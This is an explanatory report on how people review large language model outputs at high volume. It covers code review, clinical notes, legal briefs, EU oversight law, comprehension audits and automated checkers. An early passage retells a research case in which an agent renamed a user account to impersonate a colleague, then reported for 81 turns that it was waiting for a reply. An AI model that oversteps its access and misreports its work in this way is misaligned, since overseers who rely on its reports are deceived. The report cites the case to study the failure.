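# Human review of language model outputs at high volume, and tracing outputs to their evidence

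## What reviewers check and why their workload has grown

A large language model is a program that produces text or code in response to written instructions, using patterns it learned from a very large body of existing writing. Many organisations now use these models in production, where the results reach customers, patients, courts or running software. Hospitals use them to draft notes, law firms to draft briefs, and several large software companies to write most of their new code. The models make mistakes, some of them hard to see, so organisations commonly ask a reviewer, a person with relevant expertise, to approve, correct or reject each result before anyone relies on it. This arrangement raises few objections when a reviewer has ten drafts to read in a day, but it becomes controversial when there are several hundred.

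Here, an output is any text, code or proposed action that a model produces and someone has to check. Actions are included because many organisations run models as agents, programs in which the model works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as a database or a company's chat system. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell a case from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent opened the user administation page, renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only those reports would have found little to object to, because the change that needed checking was in the user directory.

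### Four review jobs

The best-documented kind of review is that of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how it usually works. An author submits the change, one or more colleagues read the altered lines and comment on them, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. Accepted changes merge into the shared code. Software checks that the code compiles and passes its tests, which leaves reviewers with questions that are harder to automate, such as whether the change solves the right problem. Newman and colleagues asked developers at a large multinational software company whether their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent since AI tools arrived. Of the 322 who answered, 71% said it had and 14% disagreed.

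Some hospitals record consultations and have a model write the note that goes into the patient's record. There is no test suite for such a note, so the doctor who saw the patient checks the drugs, doses, findings and follow-up plan against memory or, when in doubt, against the recording. Having been in the room helps, but memory fades over a day of consultations, and going back to the audio can take as long as writing the note would have.

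A legal brief is a written argument that a lawyer files with a court, citing earlier decisions as support. The reviewer has to find each decision, confirm that it contains the quoted words, and make sure that no later court overturned it. A one-minute database search shows whether a case exists. The reviewer has to read the judgment to decide whether it supports the brief's point, and two competent lawyers may disagree on whether it does.

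Research summaries are especially hard to check. They condense a set of studies for readers who will not open them, such as a policy team. To check a summary fully, the reviewer must read the studies, which is the work the summary is meant to save. The reviewer also cannot tell from the summary alone whether it leaves out a study.

### Errors that pass for correct work

Reviewers spot typing mistakes and garbled sentences easily enough. The harder problem is the subtle error: a material mistake in an otherwise plausible output, which nobody can see without checking a source, a calculation or the behaviour of the code. "Material" means large enough to change what a reader would decide or do. Five kinds matter most in the four jobs above (the examples are invented):

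- An invented source. A brief cites a 2014 appeal decision, with a plausible name and docket number, that no court ever issued.
- A real source that does not support the claim. A research summary credits a drug trial with showing fewer deaths. The trial exists, but it measured blood pressure.
- A wrong figure. A clinical note records a daily dose of 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15.
- An omission. Every line of the note is accurate, and the patient's penicillin allergy is missing.
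- Code that runs but does the wrong thing. A change to a billing system passes all its tests and charges the late fee on the due date instead of the day after.

Of these errors, the invented source probably takes the least effort to catch, because one search exposes it, and the omission probably takes the most, because there is no sentence for the reviewer to check.

Being wary of AI output gives reviewers only limited protection against errors. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they check its output at least some of the time. However, the respondents were members of the public describing their own habits, and a person can check a result without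 opening the page that would reveal the error.

Wang and colleagues sort errors by how they arise, so their categories differ from those in the list above. A "fabrication" asserts something the agent never observed, such as the invented court case. An "integration" error misreads or drops something in the agent's input, which covers the wrong dose and the missing allergy. A "decision" error is a wrong choice made despite adequate information, and the late fee would count as one if the instructions were clear. In 95 failed agent runs, most of the original errors were decision errors or fabrications, and the median original error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

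The percentages should be read with some caution because an AI model did the annotation, the runs came from research collections rather than companies' live systems, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents fail. Still, the pattern matters for review because a person who receives only the final answer does not see the contradicting evidence, even though it is in a log. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to its sources, the process that produced it, and the checks that people or programs made on it.

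### How much there is to check

The best figures on volume come from software. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, agents opened more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents opened 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the monthly total from people and agents together rose from a little under 110 million to perhaps 250 or 275 million, so agents' pull requests mostly added to everyone else's rather than replacing them.

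GitHub's percentage is a lower bound because it counts only first drafts from agents that GitHub could detect, and it does not measure lines of code. Pull requests started by agents are also more likely to change more than one file (87%, against 79% of the rest). Many pull requests belong to one-person projects, where the owner can merge a change that nobody else has read, so the totals measure how much there is to check and only loosely indicate how much is checked.

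Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But much of a reviewer's workload comes from the quantity of code, and the company reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck".

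Newer figures are higher. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude made more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution". Some of the jump from eight to 45 probably reflects a change in what was measured, since the earlier figure describes a typical engineer and the later one an average, which a few people running many agents at once could raise. Other companies report a similar trend with lower numbers. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists Google at 75% (up from 25% in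 October 2024), Snap at more than 65% and Airbnb at 60%, and notes that some firms count new code while others count shipped code.

Review hours have not grown to match. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study typically spend six to ten hours a week on review. They described more and larger pull requests, and authors who don't take proper care of the code they submit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the load on each reviewer doubled at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Adding an automatic reviewer does not necessarily reduce the work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that after GitHub projects adopted one, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each.

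Outside software, counts of outputs are scarce, but there is some evidence that people remain the main check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 in fields that included finance, technology and corporate services. Of the 31 responses that covered evaluation methods, 74% (about 23 systems) reported human checking, 52% a second model acting as judge, and 42% fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the survey does not establish that teams rely mainly on people. The result is commonly misstated as 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relying mainly on human evaluation, but 86 is the size of the whole filtered sample, which includes some pilots.

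Interviews in the same study make the finding more believable than 23 ticked boxes would alone. Pan and colleagues observe that code is a rare case because compilers and tests quickly show whether it works. Most other agents get no such quick feedback. A team whose agent prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late. An expert's opinion is therefore often the only feedback available in time.

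### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft 1,000 claim summaries a week. Each summary condenses a file (the claim form, the policy, photographs and a repair estimate) into a page, and a claims handler uses that page to decide what to pay. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 summaries are materially wrong, and nobody at the insurer knows which. One gives the repair estimate as $4,800 when the garage wrote $8,400, and another omits that the policy had lapsed.

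Four reviewers have 100 hours a week between them. A full check, with the file open beside the summary, takes 15 minutes, so they can do 400 a week. Checking all 1,000 summaries would take 250 hours a week, which would require ten reviewers. If the four pick their 400 at random, they will open about 8 of the 20 wrong summaries, and the other 12 or so will go through however careful the reviewers are. If they read all 1,000 instead, they have six minutes for each.

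Three measures describe how such a check performs. Error prevalence is the share of outputs that contain an error, here 2%. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves. If reviewers open 8 wrong summaries and approve 2, their miss rate is 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer marks as wrong. A rate of 5% would produce about 20 false alarms among the 392 correct summaries in the batch of 400.

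At these rates, the reviewers flag 26 summaries in a week, of which 6 are actually wrong. Another 14 wrong summaries reach the claims handlers, 2 because a reviewer approved them and 12 because nobody opened them. The miss rate covers only the summaries that reviewers checked, so an insurer could report a respectable miss rate and still let most of its errors through.

### Three views and four questions of fact

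People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do, and in software the disagreement has become stark. Newman and colleagues cite the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. They also cite guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project that require human review of every pull request.

One view is that an expert should still read every output, because someone has to answer for it. The insurer would then hire six more reviewers or cut its summaries to 400 a week. Another view is that software should do most of the checking, while people review samples and exceptions. People can stay more involved than they are at StrongDM. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, all those that use a model as judge keep people involved, and some send experts the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of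 the rest. A third view is that the problem lies in what reviewers receive, and that every output should come with links from its claims to their sources, a log of how the model produced it, and a record of who has checked what. The insurer's reviewer could then click on "$4,800" and see the garage's estimate. These proposals can overlap, since an automatic checker could use the links too.

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether experts still review outputs when there are more than they have time to read, or whether outputs are approved unread. If they are mostly approved unread, a rule that an expert must read everything gives people no real protection. The second is whether experts catch the errors when they do read. A high miss rate would weaken the case both for hiring six more reviewers and for automated schemes that rely on a person to settle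 the doubtful cases.

If two experienced claims reviewers give different verdicts on the same summary, the count of "20 wrong out of 1,000" is less reliable than it looks, and so is any miss rate calculated from it. Attaching evidence to each summary could cut a 15-minute check to five minutes and let reviewers check all 1,000 summaries with time to spare. But it could also do harm if an unopened link makes a wrong figure look already checked.

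## The case for an expert reading every output

Experts often know things about a case that the model was never given. A claims reviewer at the insurer may remember that the customer rang on Tuesday to withdraw half the claim, or that one garage always quotes for a full respray. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough idea of how often such knowledge matters. The researchers followed 217 hospital notes from dictation to signature and found that the signing doctors added information to 59 (27%) and deleted information from 37 (17%). Some of those changes were probably second thoughts about the dictation, but only someone who knew the patient could have made them.

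Somebody also has to answer for the result. Tate and Yang, in *Like drinking from a firehose*, point out that the law treats AI tools as property rather than persons, so a tool cannot owe anyone a duty. Final accountability falls on people, usually the organisation that uses the tool and sometimes its vendor or whoever supplied bad data. Liability does not by itself require anyone to read the output, but it gives them a practical reason to, as a recent English case shows. According to the Law Gazette, a judge in Cork & Anor v Smith queried a citation, and the junior associate who had submitted it replied with an AI-generated explanation that was also inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case had not known that the associate was using AI. Their firm, Pinsent Masons, apologised and referred itself to the profession's regulator. Anyone who had looked up the original citations could have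 corrected them before the hearing.

The objection to automated checking that is hardest to answer is that it can leave nobody who understands the output. Even if a program caught every error in a company's code, without anyone reading the code there would soon be nobody who could explain it, repair it or notice that the instructions were wrong in the first place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless." The paper focuses on AI laboratories and quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, on colleagues "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts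 less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't, without finishing significantly faster on average.

Tate and Yang describe a similar loss caused by staffing changes. Overloaded experts burn out and resign, and their employers may replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI text more readily and sign it off quickly. Other employers stop hiring juniors, which makes it unclear where the next expert reviewers will come from.

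### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 14*, available on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

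This is much weaker than a rule that an expert reads everything, because it concerns what people are able to do and scales with the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

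The European Commission's *Article 26* places a related duty on organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". That mention of support is the closest that either article comes to specifying a budget for review. Neither sets a minimum reading time or a cap on volume, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

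Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The insurer's summaries of repair claims would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

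### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, similar to the oral defence of a thesis, to test directly whether the people who approve AI-written research understand it. Auditors, preferably from outside the laboratory, first select a contribution, which is a piece of research or engineering that some person or team is accountable for. It could be a finished experiment or a change in how the laboratory trains a model, and it may include many pull requests or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Auditors can choose it at random, because it is important or novel, or because there are signs that nobody looked at it closely. They then study the code, results and decision records without telling the team.

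If the auditors go ahead, they call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. For perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. They may use software to find and display material but not to analyse it or generate answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions.

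How much they need to know depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team worked | A thorough understanding, including the reasons for decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry as a whole understands |

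The limited tier keeps the test fair, since nobody can yet fully explain why a large model behaves as it does.

The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failure. The laboratory must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authorisation to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no disciplinary action, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

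Auditors cannot examine everything, so they audit a random sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, and failures are independent, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits when a quarter of contributions would fail, but 90 when only 5% would. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a laboratory that has broadly stopped understanding its own work than at finding one neglected experiment.

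Bodkin and colleagues ask for someone to understand every contribution, not to read every output, so a researcher who had skipped some of the code could still pass an audit. The proposal is also untried. The pilot they suggest would involve 22 audits and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, plus about 150 hours from the laboratory's staff. That seems reasonable for a change to the training of a leading AI model, but far too much for a one-page claim summary. The insurer could still use the idea on a small scale. Once a week, a manager could pick a few approved summaries and ask the reviewer to explain, with the file open but without AI help, why the figures are right.

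### Hospital evidence that review works

Expert review is of little use unless reviewers find errors when they look. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated records system. After an hour's break, the physicians edited a language model's drafts for the same cases. Song and colleagues audited the 50 drafts and found one that included invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

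This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the miss rate. Even if the six readings were independent, one miss in six would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 64%. The physicians had also just written their own notes on the same patients, so the splint probably stood out more than it would on an ordinary shift. Six other drafts left something out. Song and colleagues compared those omissions with the physicians' unaided notes, which lacked the same item 58% of the time, but not with the edited notes, so the study does not show how well editing repairs an omission.

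Editing also made some notes slightly worse. Three other physicians, who did not know which version was which, rated the edited notes slightly lower than the unedited drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45), but higher for conciseness. The physicians who edited the notes removed a procedure that never happened, but they probably also removed some useful detail.

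*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on voice technology in clinics, reports a more impressive result. Human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect a patient's care, from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, which used notes from 2016, before hospitals drafted notes with large language models.

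Professional transcriptionists, whose job was to edit the software's text, reduced the number of affected notes from 138 to 32. The doctors then reduced it to 17 before signing. The transcriptionists were therefore responsible for about 88% of the improvement.

The doctors' review still roughly halved the number of bad notes, but some doctors seem to have signed without reading closely. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues doubt that doctors have time for even a superficial review. Their results are better evidence for paying people to check notes than for relying on busy experts to check them before signing.

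Neither study has much evidence on heavy workloads. The Seoul physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each edited note, so all 50 took about half an hour, and no real patients were waiting. Zhou and colleagues did not compare busy doctors with less busy ones. O'Kane and colleagues note that most evidence on accuracy comes from simulations and single sites, and that few researchers measure the work of editing. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 consultations a day would spend an hour and a half checking drafts.

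### Responsibility without time

The main objection is that a reviewer can be responsible for an output without having had a fair chance to check it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. The title describes how people may assign responsibility to someone who had only limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. At the insurer, this operator would be the reviewer who had six minutes for a 15-minute check and approved the $4,800 summary, even though the company chose the model, the volume and the number of staff.

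Tate and Yang heard about this kind of pressure at an industry panel they held for business students. Someone who knows how to prompt a model can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. They say the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed the split. These figures are an impression rather than a measurement, and the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that each review takes longer. If a report once took 40 hours to write and 10 to review, cutting the writing to two hours would reverse the shares even if the review still took 10. The number of reports may be the bigger problem. Tate and Yang say that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go".

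They conclude that organisations should treat oversight as a cost of using AI, "designed in, budgeted for, valued, and supported by organisational processes and culture". For the insurer, this would mean 250 paid hours a week that managers could not reassign when claims piled up. Not every company is heading in this direction. A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the goal was to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

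Lawyers have proposed more specific protections. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* lists four conditions from an article by Jerry Lawson: reviewers need enough time, a view of the system's sources and assumptions, authority to stop the process without being punished, and a manageable workload. LexBlog (2026) gives a very similar list and warns that "human in the loop" becomes a slogan if any one condition is missing. Formal authority is probably the easiest condition to grant and to undermine. eDiscovery Today observes that a lawyer whose employer rewards fast approvals has little practical incentive to reject anything.

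Accountability may improve checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), who found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions verified them more and showed less automation bias. But putting a reviewer's name on an approval form may not create that sense of accountability. More verification also takes more time, so accountability cannot replace the other protections.

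Bodkin and colleagues reply to Elish that the people in their audits directed the work themselves and ought to understand and control it, that they share responsibility as a team, and that the penalty is a paused release rather than a mark against an individual. This is a good answer for researchers who explain their own experiments, but a weaker one for the insurer's reviewers, who had no part in producing the summaries. For them, much depends on whether responsibility also extends to the people who set the workload. It can, as in Cork & Anor v Smith, where the judge expressed concern about the firm's failure to supervise its associate.

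If the insurer met these conditions by limiting the number of summaries instead of hiring, claims handlers would have to work from the full file for the other 600 claims each week, and the model would do less than half of what the company wanted.

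## The case for automated checking with people on samples and exceptions

A program can check all 1,000 of the insurer's summaries every week, applying the same checks to each. Supporters of automated checking would have software check every output and have people review only the outputs it flags and a random sample of those it passes. On this view, the four reviewers are wasting most of their 100 hours, because 98% of the summaries they open are fine.

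At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude already checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it merges. The company estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude as a coding tool. The estimate also comes without a false alarm rate, which matters because a tool that flagged every change would catch every bug. Even by the company's own figures, the automated reviewer would have missed about two thirds of the bugs.

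### The precedent from document review

Lawyers faced a similar choice before large language models existed. In a US lawsuit, one side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails to find them. Many lawyers assumed that having a person read everything was the safest method. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) tested that assumption with data from a 2009 exercise hosted by NIST, the US standards agency.

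The exercise used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, and mock requests for documents on subjects such as shredding and fantasy football. Two teams, the firm H5 and the University of Waterloo, handled five of the requests between them with the help of software. For comparison, law students or professional document reviewers read samples of about 7,000 documents, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how they would have done on the whole collection. Teams could appeal the reviewers' decisions, and a senior lawyer settled each appeal.

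The Waterloo team began by searching for documents and marking each one as relevant or not, which took about 22 seconds per document. The team used those decisions to train a program, originally developed to filter spam, to estimate how likely each remaining document was to be relevant. People then read the highest-scoring documents at about three seconds each. The team's four requests took 118 hours in total.

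The averages below are for two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a method finds, so it equals 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that are in fact relevant.

| Average over five requests | Teams using software | People reading everything (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
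| Share of documents that a person reads | 1.9% | 100% |

The difference in recall was not statistically significant, and it came mostly from two of the five requests. The difference in precision was significant, but it partly reflects how rare the relevant documents were. On one request, the published figures imply that the law students would have wrongly marked only about 4% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. In a collection that large, this is about 36,000 documents, enough to lower precision to 5%.

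Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged 65% of the rejections to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be open to reasonable disagreement. One reviewer, looking for messages about destroying documents, had rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11am.

The choice of teams favours the software. Grossman and Cormack picked the two teams out of eleven that they expected to make the strongest case, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. Their main results held after a statistical correction for this choice, but they show what good teams could achieve rather than what a typical firm would get.

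The arrangement was close to what supporters propose for the insurer. A person read every document that Waterloo handed over, and nobody read most of the ones it held back. Waterloo's task was easier in one way, because a reader can usually tell from an email about shredding that it is relevant, but can't tell that a summary has the wrong repair estimate without opening the file.

### A pipeline for the insurer

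An insurer that wanted to work this way might set up five stages:

1. Fixed rules check whatever needs no judgement. A short program can compare the repair estimate in the summary with the garage's total, and the date of the accident with the dates of the policy. This would catch both the $4,800 mistake and the lapsed policy, provided that the insurer stores those facts as data and not only as scanned letters.
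2. A second model reads the summary beside the file and lists discrepancies. A further model can then try to refute each item on the list, which should reduce false alarms.
3. The system gives each summary a risk score, which combines the chance of an error with the money at stake. A windscreen claim for $300 might pass with a score that would stop a fire claim for $90,000.
4. Summaries above the risk threshold go to a reviewer, together with the reasons for the flag. The insurer pays nothing until the reviewer decides.
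5. Reviewers also check a random sample of the summaries that passed. Ideally these arrive mixed in with the flagged ones, so that reviewers cannot tell which are which.

The insurer would need both rules and a model. The scoring programs in *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, illustrate this. Some of the spreadsheet programs gave credit to submissions with no valid file, yet on ordinary work the spreadsheet scores were the closest to people's, differing by an average of 3.8 points out of 100. The presentation programs correctly gave every empty or corrupt file zero, but their scores differed from people's by 9.6 points.

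Escalation can fail even when the flag is right. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged a problem 31% of the time, and no response removed the error. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out runs that a flag saved. The finding is still a reason to hold payment until the reviewer has checked the claim, instead of adding a warning that a busy claims handler can ignore.

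The random audit is probably the easiest stage to do badly. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes a project that used models to decide which of 56,198 web pages most needed review. To see what the models had missed, the researchers had another model re-examine 300 of the lower-priority pages, chosen to favour those likely to contain problems. An audit like this can find examples of missed problems, but it cannot estimate how many there are. The researchers acknowledge this and state that none of their checks amounts to validation by people. Two models that labelled the same 182 flagged cases disagreed on 44 of them, and even perfect agreement would not have shown that the labels were correct.

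### Where to set the threshold

The threshold determines how many outputs people have to read. That number can be lower if the outputs with worrying scores are the ones that are actually wrong.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. Verdicts at or above a chosen confidence passed, and the rest counted as going to a clinician. If a share *c* of the verdicts passes, a share *a* of those is correct, and clinicians resolve a share *h* of the others correctly, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

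*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The researchers used half the cases to pick each system's threshold, choosing the one that required the least human review among those that exceeded the target by at least five percentage points. They then tested that threshold on the other half. To qualify at a 76% target, a system needed a lower confidence bound on *R* of at least 76%.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at the same target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong verdict, the correct one would have the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5, against 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. An organisation that chose on accuracy alone could pay for a third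 more review.

The size of the gap is somewhat noisy because the systems' confidence scores are round numbers, so the threshold can only move from one score to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced just five different scores, and it qualified only when every case went to people.

A bigger limitation is that no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would resolve 90% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 with reviewers right 67.7% of the time, so the result does not depend on highly accurate reviewers. But the target was modest, and the figures for Sonnet 5 imply that about 16% of the verdicts no one reviewed were wrong. At a target of 85%, every system would have had to send more than 90% of its cases to people, and no threshold could have raised any system's accuracy above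 the 90% assumed for the reviewers.

The insurer's summaries are already 98% correct. Its risk score would have to identify the 2% that are wrong, which is harder than improving on systems that are wrong a quarter of the time.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose the insurer audits 100 randomly chosen summaries a week, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. If 2% of summaries are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Even a reviewer who never misses an error would therefore find none in roughly one week out of eight.

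Now suppose the reviewer catches only half of the errors. Each summary in the sample then has a 1% chance of producing a recorded error, and the chance of recording none rises to 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, the estimated error rate will be 1%, half of its true value. A larger sample makes the estimate vary less but doesn't reduce this bias. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 summaries, the estimate would still be about 1%.

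An audit that finds no errors is therefore only limited reassurance. If a reviewer finds none in 100 summaries, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3% if the reviewer catches every error and nearly 6% if the reviewer catches half. The reviewer who catches half would need to check 299 summaries, or about 75 hours' work, to have a 95% chance of recording even one error.

The insurer could pool its audits over a month or two, which helps if the error rate stays steady. It could also plant known errors in the sample. If reviewers caught 10 out of 20, the insurer would know to double its estimate of the error rate.

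An audit of the summaries that passed also becomes less informative as the earlier stages improve. If those stages stop 12 of the 20 wrong summaries, a sample of 100 from those that passed has a more than 40% chance of containing no wrong ones.

### How accurate automated reviewers are

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports both the false alarms and the misses of an automated reviewer, while other measurements often cover only one. The researchers used GPT-5 to build a checker that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures, then discards false alarms in a second pass. They checked 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%.

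To measure recall, they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker found 60.0% of the mistakes. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). OpenAI has since released stronger models, so recall may be higher now, but a checker that misses 40% of mistakes is far from able to work alone.

The precision figure would probably not hold for the insurer. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers it checked, and the test used 60 papers in which it had flagged something potentially serious. If only one document in 50 contains an error, a checker with the same tendency to raise false alarms will raise many more of them for each real error it finds.

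Those mistakes had a right answer, but automated reviewers do worse when the verdict depends on expert taste. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 judgements from researchers who compared literature reviews in their own fields. Rankings by off-the-shelf models had a correlation of only 0.467 with the experts' rankings (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). A judge calibrated on the experts' decisions reached about 0.78, comparable to the consistency between experts. The insurer could likewise calibrate its checker on its reviewers' past decisions, although experts would first have to make those decisions carefully.

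*PaperCritic* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three experts and a model rated 226 review comments on seven conference submissions, using criteria such as soundness. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.624, slightly above the 0.597 among the experts. The sample is small and the experts' agreement is a fairly low standard to match, but the result suggests that a model can sometimes stand in for one more expert opinion.

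The hardest test of this kind involves research proposals, which can't be checked against a file. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the other models had scores that could have come from guessing.

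At first, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence. It reached 77% in the final benchmark, which includes only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. So the models did badly on cases that had become fairly clear to people.

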